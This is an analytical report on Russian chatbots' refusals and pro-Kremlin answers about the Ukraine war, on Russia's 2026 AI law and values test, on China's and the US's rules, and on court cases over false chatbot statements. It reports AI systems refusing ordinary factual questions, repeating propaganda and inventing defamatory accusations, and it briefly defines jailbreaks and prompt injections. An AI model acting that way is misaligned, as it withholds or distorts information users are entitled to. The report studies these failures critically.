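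The audit used seven questions per language, and Alice refused six in English and none in Russian. If language made no difference, a gap that large would appear less than once in a hundred such tests. The figure of 86% is much less reliable. Even if the seven questions were a random sample of everything people ask about the war, the true share could be anywhere from about 42% to over 99%. They are not a random sample, because Samokhodskyi picked subjects on which he expected propaganda. The audit therefore supports the statement that Alice repeats Kremlin claims to Russian speakers on several central subjects, but it doesn't show what share of Alice's war answers are false.

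A smaller test half a year later had more mixed results. On 21 July 2026 the staff of Russia Matters, a website on US–Russian relations, put nine questions in English to Alice and four other chatbots, once each, and published the replies in *How Biased Are Chatbots on Ukraine War?* (2026). Alice at first declined three questions, all about blame: who started the war, who is responsible for starting it and who is responsible for its continuation. It answered the other six at some length.

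One of those six answers would be dangerous for a Russian citizen to post. Asked whether the conflict was a war or a special military operation, Alice replied "It is a war" and added that international legal analysis had characterised it as an act of aggression. Russian courts have fined people for less explicit statements, including the man with a row of asterisks on his car window. Alice's answer on the state of the front cited the Ukrainian monitoring group DeepState and *The Economist*, so Yandex does not confine Alice to Russian sources, at least in English.

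The refusals look automatic. When the staff asked Alice in English who started the war, it replied in Russian that there are topics on which it could be mistaken and that it had better stay silent. When they added "In English", it answered "Russia". Kent had received nearly the same sentence when asking about propaganda in Russia, and Res Publica quotes it as the text that replaced the correct answer about Bucha. A model composing a new reply each time would be unlikely to produce the same words for such different questions.

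Kent's test also shows why a single run can mislead. When he asked more than once whether Putin was a dictator, one reply was the standard refusal and another was that Putin had been openly trying to intimidate the opposition. Some of the results from Samokhodskyi and Russia Matters might have changed if they had repeated their questions twenty times.

### A larger study of refusals

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) has a large sample but includes no questions about the war. The researchers, from Ghent University in Belgium, used 156,486 answers from 14 models to the request "Tell me about" followed by a name. The names belonged to 2,371 politicians, activists, diplomats, soldiers and political scientists, and the requests were in up to six languages. Refusals made up 3.3% of the answers.

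YandexGPT (the family of models behind Alice) and GigaChat stood out because both refused most often in Russian and most often about people born in Russia. Res Publica puts YandexGPT's refusal rate in Russian at 27%, roughly eight times the average for the whole dataset. The study tested YandexGPT 4 Lite, a small model that is now old, so the rate may be quite different today.

The researchers also sorted refusals by their likely cause. When exactly the same text appeared in reply to many different requests, they classed it as canned and inferred that a filter had substituted it for the model's answer. They attributed refusals with varied wording to fine-tuning. GigaChat and YandexGPT gave canned refusals. Among the other models, only the Chinese chatbot Wenxiaoyan did, and rarely. YandexGPT also gave many refusals in varied wording, so Yandex probably used both methods. Asked about Hunter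 Biden, the son of the former American president, YandexGPT replied in Russian that many websites had information on the topic and linked to Yandex's search page.

Some of these refusals may simply reflect a lack of information. A model with little information about a minor diplomat should say so, and Noels and colleagues acknowledge that their method can count such replies as refusals. But a lack of information would not easily explain why Russian models refused most often when asked about Russians, since they should have the most text about Russians.

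The study also measured omissions, which a user is less likely to notice than a refusal. If 80% of the models mentioned that a person had been accused of war crimes, for example, the researchers counted an omission against any model that left this out. YandexGPT had one of the higher omission rates, but its answers were shorter than average, which leaves less room for detail, and most of the models used for comparison were Western.

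### War pictures from Kandinsky

An audit of image generators shows how poorly a filter can match the law it presumably implements. In March 2024, Makhortykh and Bareikytė asked Kandinsky and Midjourney, an American system, for pictures of 41 Ukrainian cities and towns (*Generic visuality of war?*, 2025). Each prompt described the place as under attack, occupied or liberated, by either Russia or NATO, which made 246 combinations. Many were fictional, since NATO has not attacked any Ukrainian city.

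Midjourney produced a picture for every prompt, while Kandinsky blocked 49% of them, including every request for a city under attack by Russia. Kandinsky did draw some cities under attack by NATO, so a general ban on violent images does not fully explain the blocking.

The 49% understates how much Kandinsky blocked. The researchers had planned to include Ukraine as a third party, but Kandinsky refused any prompt containing the word "Ukraine", so they dropped those prompts. With those prompts included, the blocked share would have been about two-thirds.

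Kandinsky also blocked some requests for pictures of cities "liberated" by Russia, the Kremlin's own term, but fulfilled some for cities "occupied" by Russia, a term that Makhortykh and Bareikytė think may be illegal there. A filter designed to enforce the law would have done the reverse. Sber most likely blocked combinations of words that sounded risky, without working out which statements the law forbids. The filter may have changed many times since 2024, so the audit is better evidence of how such filters go wrong than of what Kandinsky draws today.

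### How much of this comes from the offences?

Yandex's virtual assistant, Alice, was avoiding political questions long before parliament passed the March 2022 laws on "fakes" about the army. In August 2018, users found that when they asked why Putin lies, Alice replied that he knew no other way. Meduza's *A Russian-speaking virtual assistant briefly rips into Vladimir Putin* (2018) reported that by the morning of 6 August, Alice had stopped answering such questions and offered a joke or a web search instead. Yandex presumably changed the responses because mocking the president was bad for business in Russia, or because someone had complained.

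Russian chatbots also avoid many subjects besides the army, including a novel, Hunter Biden and whether Russia is a democracy. Other laws, such as the ban on the "LGBT movement" as extremist, explain some of this avoidance, and ordinary caution explains some of the rest. In July 2026 Alice described the invasion as a war and an act of aggression. A system built mainly around Articles 207.3 and 20.3.3 should have been least likely to give that answer. But Russia Matters asked in English, and Yandex may well check Russian answers more strictly.

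Training data is another possible cause, because a model trained on Russian text will learn the claims that are common in it. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, measured how far three Western models agreed with pro-Russian and pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in 112 languages. On a scale from −100 (complete agreement with the Ukrainian side) to 100 (complete agreement with the Russian side), the average was −70 in Ukrainian and −45 in Russian, so the answers in Russian still leaned towards Ukraine, but less strongly. On Policy Genome's seven questions in Russian, Alice endorsed Kremlin propaganda six times, the Chinese model DeepSeek twice, and the four Western models never. The Russian language alone therefore does not explain Alice's answers, though Yandex may have trained it on a different selection of Russian text.

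Research on Chinese models separates these causes better. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions on Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five others, 100 times each. Each model behaved differently in Chinese and in English, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models, which suggests that training text is not the main cause of refusals. The gap between Chinese and foreign models narrowed on harmless questions, which suggests that weaker technology or different customers are not the cause either. Pan and Xu conclude that state regulation is probably an important factor but caution that their comparison does not prove it.

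Nobody seems to have run a comparable study on Russian models and the war. Even with that design, it would be hard to separate the effect of the offences from that of political pressure, because both affect the same questions. Kraynov's remarks are the most direct evidence that the offences matter, since he mentioned criminal prosecution when he explained the silence about Bucha and Donbas. But he was defending his company against an official who had just complained about its product, and fear of the law was a convenient explanation. Medvedev's threat was not based on any offence, and GigaChat's sudden shift towards state agencies followed embarrassing publicity about "foreign agents", not a case about the army.

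The threat of prosecution under Article 207.3 also explains a chatbot's refusal to discuss Bucha better than it explains propaganda, since refusing is enough to keep the company safe. Alice did refuse in May 2024. By January 2026, if Policy Genome's small sample is a fair guide, it was telling Russian speakers that the massacre had been staged. That answer gave Yandex no further protection from prosecution, but it was the single answer that Ashmanov had demanded. Res Publica reports that the state's presidential academy later ranked chatbots by their commitment to "ideological sovereignty" and put Alice first. Political pressure therefore explains the change more convincingly, although the 2024 complaints and the 2026 audit may have involved different versions of Alice.

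The offences may have had a larger effect indirectly, by reducing the text that chatbots can draw on. The war coverage that Russian newsrooms deleted in March 2022 is no longer on the sites that a chatbot searches, and neither are any old posts that people have since removed. Developers who collect training text today will also find less of both. Pan and Xu describe the same effect in China, where decades of censorship have left gaps in the text available for training. In Russia, such gaps would push a model towards the official account even if a company like Yandex did not filter its answers.

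## What do governments already require AI providers to make their systems say or withhold?

In 2024, when Yandex kept Alice silent about Bucha, Russia had no law specifically about what an AI system could tell its users. Parliament passed one in July 2026. An early draft would have made companies liable for unlawful answers, including those that broke the wartime speech laws. The final version instead offers developers a special status if their models pass a test of legality and "traditional values". China has had a compulsory test since 2023, and in 2025 the United States set conditions for the models its government agencies buy.

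### The Russian draft of March 2026

Russia's Ministry of Digital Development published its AI bill on 18 March 2026 and took comments until 15 April. In *The digital ministry presents a bill on regulating artificial intelligence* (2026), the law firm KKMP described the bill as the country's first framework law for the whole field of AI.

Under Article 11 of the draft, the developer of a model, the operator of a system and the owner of a service would all have been liable for a result that broke Russian law if they "knew or should have known of the possibility" of such a result, according to the text that T-invariant quotes. These may be different companies. If a tutoring firm builds an app on Sber's GigaChat, for example, Sber is the developer and the tutoring firm owns the service. The draft set no new penalties for unlawful results and referred to existing legislation.

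The draft required much less than Article 207.3, which on paper applies only to people who know that what they say is false. A company would only have needed to know that its system might produce something unlawful, as every provider of a language model does. The wording also seems to have presumed that the company knew this unless the investigation proved otherwise.

The main protection for companies was an exemption for those that had taken "exhaustive measures" to prevent the result and had otherwise obeyed the law. T-invariant gives the example of a model that calls a Russian soldier an "occupier". The developer would not automatically be liable for discrediting the armed forces, because it could argue that it had done everything possible to prevent that answer.

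It is unclear what "exhaustive" would have meant for an output filter. A provider can nearly always make its filter stricter by blocking more lawful answers, so a prosecutor could argue at almost any setting that the provider had not exhausted its options. Only refusing the whole subject would clearly have been exhaustive.

T-invariant expected Yandex and Sber to be able to defend themselves, while small open-source developers might lack the resources to prove what they had done. It also noted that a determined FSB officer could use a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions) to obtain a forbidden answer. The draft did not specify whether an answer obtained this way would count against the provider.

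Other provisions would have required operators to test their systems for uses that could break Russian law, according to Digital Watch's *Russia advances draft AI regulation framework*. Users would have been required to use AI only for lawful purposes and not to circumvent its built-in controls. T-invariant warned that this could make asking an ordinary question risky, because a user may not know that the information is forbidden, and companies such as Yandex keep chat histories that the police can obtain.

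### What parliament passed

The government cut the bill from 21 articles to 13 in June, according to Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill* (2026). Companies had objected that it would raise their costs, slow new products and push development abroad. The presidential council on civil legislation had also criticised the draft, partly because some provisions contradicted the Civil Code, as the law firm Denuo reports in *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Denuo says the provisions the drafters removed included those on liability and a ban on cross-border AI.

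The Duma then held all three readings on 7 and 8 July. Meduza's *Russia's State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026) reports that the bill kept a principle of "consideration and respect for traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" that companies had questioned. President Putin signed the bill, and the official legal portal published it on 26 July, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). The general provisions of the law, now Federal Law No. 243-FZ, took effect on 1 September 2026, and the duties of certified developers begin on 1 March 2027.

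It is less clear whether parliament abandoned liability or only postponed it, though postponement seems the better description. www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) reported in June that the government had left responsibility for AI results to later subordinate acts. sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) explains that violators of the new law or its regulations will be liable, but that the authorities have not yet introduced specific penalties. A ministry cannot create a new federal fine by regulation, so parliament would have to amend the Code of Administrative Offences, as it did in March 2022 for discrediting the armed forces.

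Although Article 11 was removed, the 2022 offences remain in force, and a prosecutor could still try to use them against a company over a chatbot's answer. The draft would have made that easier by specifying which companies were responsible and what they had to know.

The duty on users also seems to have been dropped. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) describes duties for developers, those who offer models to the public and large websites, but none for users.

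### Sovereign and national models

The final law concerns large foundation models, which it defines as general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts). According to *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026), the definition covers GigaChat, YandexGPT and foreign systems such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

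A developer under Russian control can apply for "sovereign" or "national" status for its model. The developer of a sovereign model must do every stage of the work itself and be able to reproduce the whole process, including the training. A national model can build on foreign components if they have an open-source licence. Both kinds of model must process users' requests and store data in Russian-owned data centres in Russia, and need confirmation that they comply with Russian law and traditional values.

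An anonymous industry source told the business outlet RBC that Sber's model fits the first category and Yandex's the second. The source's opinion is consistent with Gref's disputed remark about the origin of Yandex's model but doesn't confirm it.

BFM's *In Russia, AI can be checked for spirituality and morality* (2026) reports that certification is voluntary and that passing gives access to state support, including government contracts. Anyone can still offer an uncertified chatbot to the public. The law also does not ban foreign models. Many Russian services run on open models such as DeepSeek, and experts told the newspaper Izvestia that a ban would have shut down working products.

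Calling the test "voluntary" is slightly misleading because the rewards for passing are large. The government can reserve certain uses for sovereign and national models, and the bill's explanatory note connects these uses mainly with state information systems. According to SecurityLab's *Russian AI models will have to take a traditional-values test for state support* (2026), certified models would also have access to data from those systems and priority in some sectors, starting with education and public services. A company that wants its chatbot in Russian schools therefore has a strong reason to take the test. If a system already used a large model on 1 March 2027 and its data stays in Russia, the government cannot make its owner switch to a certified model before September 2032.

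From March 2027, the law also lets certified developers train sovereign and national models on copyrighted works without the owners' consent, as long as they acquired a copy legally or the work is publicly available without technical barriers. This could be worth more than a subsidy to companies that need enormous amounts of text. But a developer has to train a model before anyone can test its answers, so it is unclear whether the exemption would still cover the training if the model failed the test.

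### The values test

Neither the law nor its regulations had set a final procedure for the test by the end of November 2026. Officials and companies discussed one version in the summer, and the ministry published a rather different draft in the autumn.

Under the summer plan, which SecurityLab summarised from a report in the newspaper Vedomosti, a developer would first test its own model and submit the results with a description of the model's design and filters. An accredited laboratory would then check the results using benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in the input to make the model break its rules). The FSB, the digital ministry and the agency for technical and export control would help set the criteria. A government commission would receive the laboratory's conclusions, and the digital ministry would make the final decision.

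The values would come from the existing list in presidential decree No. 809, so no new list would be needed. The March draft had a similar list that included patriotism, "service to the Fatherland and responsibility for its fate", justice, humanism and "historical memory". According to SecurityLab, the main unsolved problem in August was turning these values into measurable criteria. Humanism and justice could support almost any answer about a war, and two examiners could reasonably disagree about what they require.

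On 27 November the ministry published a package of draft regulations for public discussion, according to CNews's *The digital ministry proposes rules for AI development in Russia* (2026). The television channel Dozhd, one of the applicants in the *Novaya Gazeta* case, found the testing procedure on the government's portal and described it in *The digital ministry drafts rules for checking AI models against traditional values* (2026). In this version a single state body, the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences, does all the testing at public expense. The developer must disclose the model's architecture and number of parameters and give the institute unlimited access to the model through a programming interface. Examiners then compare the model's answers with "reference data", partly by using other AI models as graders. The ministry wants the rules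 to take effect on 1 March 2027.

This test could cover the war through its requirement to comply with Russian law. If the examiners ask what happened in Bucha, an answer that blames Russian troops would repeat a statement for which courts have imprisoned people under Article 207.3. An institute that applied the courts' reading of the law would have to fail that answer. Dozhd's report gives no sample questions, so this is an inference, but a state that has prosecuted hundreds of people over such statements seems unlikely to leave them out.

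How the institute would mark a refusal matters more. If the examiners look only for unlawful statements, a chatbot that refuses to discuss Bucha passes, and developers have a reason to choose silence, as Yandex did in 2024. If the examiners compare each answer with a reference answer, a refusal could count as wrong. Developers would then have a reason to train their models to give the official account. That is a much stronger demand than the 2022 offences make, since a Russian citizen can avoid prison under them by saying nothing about the war.

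Putin's remarks, quoted by Dozhd, suggest that the state cares about what models say as well as what they leave out. He argued that a model trained on "alien values" imperceptibly suggests those values to its users, and that Russia should therefore control the behaviour of its own models.

Under the draft, the test tasks would also be updated and published, though no more than once a year. This could give developers and the public a more specific idea of what the state objects to than defendants in discrediting cases had. Developers could also prepare their models for the published questions, and a pass would then show little about how a model answers other questions.

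A certificate also describes a model as it was on the day of the test. Experts who spoke to Vedomosti wanted rules for retesting after an update. GigaChat's news recommendations changed in one day, and a provider could undo such a change just as quickly after passing the test. Unlimited access would help the institute notice this, but only if it kept testing the model.

### China's compulsory assessment

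In *Russia wants to create a "sovereign" AI with "correct" values*, the Ukrainian technology outlet dev.ua compared the Russian plan with China's requirement that models reflect "core socialist values". The two are similar, but China's rules are stricter in that they apply to any company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public.

China's Cyberspace Administration and six other state bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023. Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold core socialist values. It prohibits content that other laws already ban, such as incitement to subvert state power, material that harms the country's image, and "false and harmful information". Article 9 holds providers responsible as producers of online content. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers unlawful output to stop generating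 it, remove it, correct the model through further training and report to the authorities.

The drafters softened these rules too. Their April 2023 draft for comment required generated content to be true and accurate, which no language model can guarantee. The final text calls for providers to take effective measures to make their output more accurate and reliable.

Under Article 17, a service that can influence public opinion needs a security assessment and must register its algorithm with the authorities. A standard from February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, explains how to carry out the assessment. A national standard with a similar title, GB/T 45654-2025, followed and took effect in November 2025. The provider can run the tests itself or hire another organisation, and it submits the results when it registers. The 2024 text sets these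 thresholds:

| Set of questions | Minimum size of the set | Questions drawn for the test | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions covering 31 listed risks | 2,000 | At least 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | At least 300 | No more than 5% refused |

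Under the Chinese approach, a model can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 general questions and still pass. Russia's Article 207.3 has no such tolerance, because a person commits the offence with a single statement. The Chinese approach fits the technology better, because a provider can measure and reduce its model's rate of forbidden answers but cannot eliminate them.

The third set of questions prevents a provider from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything. In a test of 300 such questions, the model can refuse no more than 15. The set must cover China's political system, image, history, and heroes and martyrs, so a provider cannot make its model avoid those subjects altogether. Alice, which refused six of Policy Genome's seven questions in English, would fail badly if this set included questions like those. A Chinese model has to give acceptable answers, which on a sensitive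 military subject may well mean repeating the official account.

The penalties fall mainly on the service. Where no other law sets a penalty, the authorities can issue a warning, order corrections and, in serious cases or if the provider refuses, suspend the service. A provider cannot lawfully launch without completing the assessment and registration, so in practice the system works much like a licence.

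### The heroes and martyrs offence

China also has a criminal offence that resembles Russia's more closely, although legislators wrote it for people, not AI. Article 299-1 of the Criminal Law, which took effect on 1 March 2021, punishes anyone who insults, slanders or otherwise damages the reputation of heroes and martyrs, if this harms the public interest and the circumstances are serious. The maximum sentence is three years in prison.

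It was first used against a blogger who questioned a military death toll. In February 2021 China announced that four of its soldiers had died in a clash with Indian troops in the Galwan Valley the previous June. Qiu Ziming, who had about 2.5 million followers on the social network Weibo, suggested that the true number was higher and that a commander had survived because of his rank. In May a court in Nanjing sentenced him to eight months in prison and ordered him to apologise publicly.

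Aleksandra Skochilenko similarly put a higher figure for Russian deaths than the Defence Ministry's on a price tag. In both cases the state controlled the information that could have shown who was right. Her sentence was more than ten times as long, though it covered five messages, not just the one about casualties.

Qiu posted his comments on 19 February, ten days before the new article took effect. Chinese prosecutors had a better argument for applying it retroactively than Russia's continuing-violation doctrine. They argued that the posts already broke an older public-order law with a higher maximum sentence, so applying the new article was more lenient. Many legal systems allow a more lenient new law to apply to earlier acts. But the argument works only if the older offence, "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", covered the posts, and that offence is vague enough to cover almost anything.

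The Chinese article is narrower than Russia's in some ways. It protects the reputation of particular people or groups, most of them dead, rather than the army's conduct in general. It also requires harm to the public interest, which Article 207.3 does not. But a prosecutor can rely on insult without proving a false statement of fact, as in Russian discrediting cases. The offence also covers wars that ended long ago. In May 2022 a court sentenced the journalist Luo Changping to seven months for a post mocking Chinese soldiers who froze to death in the Korean War.

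This offence affects chatbots indirectly, because the 2023 measures prohibit content that other laws ban, and the standard requires models to answer questions about heroes and martyrs. If a user asks how many Chinese soldiers died at Galwan, the official figure of four is the safest answer for the provider, because an answer that treats other estimates as more credible would repeat what Qiu suggested.

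### The American purchasing order

The United States chose a much weaker measure. On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", is that a model should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", is that a model should be a non-partisan tool, and its developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

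In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance on putting these conditions into agency contracts (memorandum M-26-04). A vendor can show compliance largely by disclosing documents about how its model works. If a vendor breaks the terms and does not fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and make the vendor pay for removing the system. Breaking the terms is not an offence, and the order does not stop the vendor from selling the same model to everyone else.

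The order does not mention wars or make an official account the test of what is true. Under its first principle, the better answer about a disputed air strike would set out the conflicting evidence. Fadeyev praised ChatGPT for roughly this approach, which is close to the opposite of the rule in Russian courts.

The neutrality principle is more open to abuse. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological "dogma", so the government has taken a side in one political dispute while demanding neutrality from vendors. Officials also judge whether a vendor has complied. An agency that disliked a model's answers about a war involving the United States could call them biased, and a company with large federal contracts might adjust its public product to avoid the argument, since maintaining two versions costs money. That incentive is much weaker than the threat of prison,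 and a company that doesn't sell to the government can ignore it.

### Comparing the forms of control

These instruments differ in what brings about a penalty, and in what a company or person stands to lose.

| Instrument | Form | What triggers it | What the company or person can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's Articles 207.3 and 20.3.3 | Criminal and administrative offences | One statement | Money or liberty |
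| Russia's March 2026 draft (dropped) | Liability under existing offences | One unlawful output, unless the company took "exhaustive measures" | Whatever the existing offence allows |
| Russia's Law 243-FZ | Voluntary certification | Failing the legality and values test | State support, reserved uses, copyright exemption |
| China's 2023 measures and security standard | Compulsory assessment, close to a licence | Failing the assessment, or unlawful output after launch | The right to offer the service |
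| China's Article 299-1 | Criminal offence | A serious insult or slander against heroes and martyrs | Up to three years' liberty |
| US Executive Order 14319 | Purchasing condition | Breach of contract terms | The contract and the cost of removing the system |
| Pressure on Yandex over Alice | Informal | An official's displeasure | Uncertain; one official suggested "foreign agent" status |

China's Article 299-1 is the closest match to Russia's 2022 offences. Individuals can go to prison under it for what they say about soldiers, and China first used it to punish a man who doubted an official casualty figure. But it cannot be a copy of Russia's laws, because China adopted it a year earlier. Two governments with an interest in controlling accounts of their armies seem to have arrived at similar rules separately, which is a reason to be cautious about treating later resemblances as evidence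 of Russian influence.

Among the rules written for AI, Russia's abandoned draft came closest to the 2022 laws. It would have extended their offences to AI companies with a weaker knowledge requirement, so a single answer about Bucha could have led to a case. Russian lawmakers had strong political reasons to keep that provision, but they removed it after companies complained that the bill would make AI more expensive and slower to develop. A state that wants its own AI industry has a reason not to make developers afraid to release their models, whereas Russia had no comparable reason to avoid punishing individuals for their comments.

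Like the offences, the two testing systems let the state decide which statements are acceptable, and a true statement about a war can be the wrong answer. But officials judge the model as a whole, usually before most people have used it, and nobody goes to prison for an individual answer. The tests may well control more of what people read than the offences do, even though they look milder, because an offence leaves each speaker to decide whether to take the risk, while a test changes the answers that millions of users receive. Those users cannot tell which answers the provider adjusted to pass.

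Informal pressure is the hardest form to compare because it leaves no text to examine. Alice shifted from silence towards the official account before Law 243-FZ existed and without any known prosecution. A certificate that rewards the official account would therefore formalise what at least one large Russian provider was already doing.

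## Is a chatbot's answer a publication, and who would be its publisher?

Article 207.3 punishes people for publicly spreading statements they know to be false. A court applying such a rule to a chatbot would have to decide whose statement an answer is, whether giving it to one user counts as spreading it, and who knew it was false. Newspaper articles are much easier to judge. When Novaya Gazeta published its editorial calling the invasion a war, a journalist wrote the words and an editor decided to print them. Every reader saw the same text, anyone could read it, and the staff could check it before it appeared.

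A chatbot's answer about Bucha shares these features only in part:

| Feature of a newspaper article | A chatbot's answer |
|---|---|
| An author | A program generates the words, and no person composes them |
| A decision to publish | The provider decides to offer the service, but nobody decides to release this answer |
| A fixed text | The next user who asks may get different words, or a different claim |
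| A public audience | Usually one reader, although many users may get similar answers |
| A person who can know it is false | Nobody at the company sees the answer first, but staff may learn of it later |

### Statements without a human writer

German courts have held a company responsible even when no human wrote the text. The most detailed ruling concerns AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google shows with its search results. A Munich publishing house complained about the overview that appeared when someone searched for the name of its online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices, such as luring customers into subscriptions and often changing its name. The program had apparently confused the publisher with other companies. The source it cited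 first, a law firm's warning, did not mention the publisher.

Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. On 28 May 2026 LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, held that the AI overview was Google's own statement. The overview evaluated the search results in its own words and structure, and it made accusations that appeared on none of the linked pages. The judges attributed these accusations to Google because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms. They did not need to find that any employee had written or read the text. The court's theory of liability was unusual, although the falsehood was ordinary, as Vetrugno (2026) observes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*

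The judges added that the publisher might otherwise have nobody to sue, since the websites had never made the accusations. That is a good reason to give an injured company a remedy, but a weaker one for a state to punish an answer about Bucha, because many published reports say that Russian troops killed civilians there, and anyone who disputes this can challenge those who published them. The most important fact in Munich was also that the program had added accusations of its own, which an accurate summary of those reports would not do.

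The ruling is an interim injunction, an order to stop while the dispute continues. German law does not require fault for such an order, so the judges did not decide whether Google deserved punishment for the original answer. Google risks a fine of up to 250,000 euros each time it repeats the claims. Google called the errors narrow and specific and said it would appeal, according to TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*.

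### The same question, different answers

The Munich publisher's evidence also shows how much a generated text can change. The same search produced one overview on 20 January 2026 and a differently worded one on 26 January. On 10 February, after the publisher's lawyers had complained, the overview was still similar in substance. Later the search returned a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. The accusation therefore lasted at least three weeks, although its wording changed. The injunction accounts for this by listing eight claims about the publisher rather than one forbidden text, so rewording them would probably not be enough to comply.

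Chatbots' answers about the war in Ukraine have shown similar instability. For *LLMs as information warriors?*, Makhortykh, Baghumyan and colleagues (2024) put 28 questions to three Western chatbots in English, Ukrainian and Russian, in October 2023 and again in May 2024. One question was whether Ukraine had made up the Bucha massacre. In English, Perplexity went from 17 accurate answers to 27. Google's chatbot improved in English but got worse in languages with less training text. These products are now long out of date, and because each question was asked only once per round, chance may explain some of the changes. Still, a regulator's test of Perplexity in October would have been a poor guide to its answers in May.

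The best recent measurements compare models' responses across languages. The gap Chupilkin found between Ukrainian and Russian extends to languages spoken far from the war. On the same scale, where −100 is complete agreement with the Ukrainian side, responses in Swedish scored −54, those in Mandarin −43, and those in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic, −27. Each model rated twenty statements ten times in every language.

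However, the models were rating arguments, such as whether NATO's expansion bears substantial responsibility for the war. A model could rate that statement differently in Swedish and Mandarin and still give the same account of Bucha in both. The translations were also automatic, so some of the gaps may come from small changes in meaning. The study averages the ten repetitions, so it does not report how often a model changed its answer between attempts. Evidence of this is thinner and includes small tests such as Kent's repeated questions to Alice.

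This kind of variation makes it difficult to prove that a chatbot gave a particular answer. Suppose a chatbot blames Russian troops for Bucha in 5% of its answers and refuses to reply in the rest. An official who asks once will almost certainly see a refusal. After 20 attempts, the official has a 64% chance of having seen the forbidden answer at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰), and it takes 59 attempts to raise that chance to 95%. A user who received the answer may have only a screenshot, and the provider cannot disprove the screenshot by asking the chatbot again. Unless the company keeps chat histories, the exact text may be impossible to recover.

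Some output is fixed, though, such as Alice's standard refusal. A model can also memorise passages from its training text. LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), a copyright ruling, held that a memorised work is physically fixed in the model and that a court can detect this by comparing the original with the output of a simple prompt. A prosecutor might try to argue similarly that a model "contains" a forbidden statement about the army. But that comparison requires a particular original text, and a claim about Bucha has none because it can be worded in many ways.

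### Is a private reply public?

In defamation law, "publication" means communicating a statement to at least one person other than its subject. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a case in the US state of Georgia, that person was a journalist named Riehl, who had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT wrongly stated that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling money. Walters lost in May 2025, but *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025) does not list the lack of other readers among the reasons.

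Criminal offences of "public" dissemination normally require more than one recipient. Under the Russian reading, two are enough, and investigators counted Sergei Klokov's three phone calls to different people as public. One chatbot answer to one user would therefore not be an offence, but the same statement to a second user might be. The provider could object that each conversation is private, but that seems a weak objection for a service that answers anyone who asks. A telephone line that plays a recording to every caller has a public audience, although each caller listens alone. Unlike the recording, a chatbot's answers may vary, so a court would first have to establish that several users had received substantially the same claim.

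Proving that a chatbot's answer reached other people may be hard, as a case in Delaware shows. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google over a long list of invented accusations, including sexual assault and taking part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He alleges that 2,843,917 people received false statements about him, a figure that came from Google's own chatbot. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to trust the chatbot about its audience but not about him. In a ruling of 24 July, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) accepted the figure for now, because Delaware judges ask at this stage only whether a claim is possible. The figure could easily be another invention, since chatbots do not normally have access to other users' conversations. Google's records would be much better evidence.

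Some chatbots reply in public. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X and answers users under their posts. On 6 August 2025 it replied to a German user with a list of organisations it described as heavily dependent on state funding. One was Campact, a campaign group that denies receiving any government money. Campact found out because anyone on X could read the exchange, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*.

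In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court ordered xAI to stop spreading the claim (LG Hamburg, 2025). It held that xAI had at least adopted Grok's statements as its own by presenting them on its account. The judges wrote that readers would not discount the statements for being machine-generated, since Grok describes its answers as based on facts. This was also an interim order, and the judges treated the claim as untrue for the purposes of the proceedings because xAI had offered no evidence that it was true. That is less arbitrary than it sounds, because xAI had a chance to present evidence, whereas Russian courts refused to admit the United Nations reports in Igor Orlovsky's case.

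The Hamburg reasoning depends on the account being public, so it does not settle what would happen if Grok made the same claim in a private chat. The Munich ruling goes further, because each overview appeared to whoever ran the search and the judges based Google's responsibility on how the text came about, regardless of where it appeared.

### The user who asks and the user who reposts

A person who asks a chatbot what happened in Bucha and reads the reply has not disseminated anything. If they copy the reply into a post on VKontakte, they have chosen a text, fixed its wording, and given it an audience, and they had time to check it first. Article 207.3 punishes dissemination, so it would not help them that a program wrote the words, just as it did not help the seventeen-year-old in Novosibirsk that a Ukrainian official had written the claim he reposted.

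In a fair trial, a user charged with knowingly spreading false information could reasonably argue that they had trusted the chatbot, particularly if the provider advertised it as reliable. This defence would probably achieve little before Russian judges, who inferred knowledge because an official account was available.

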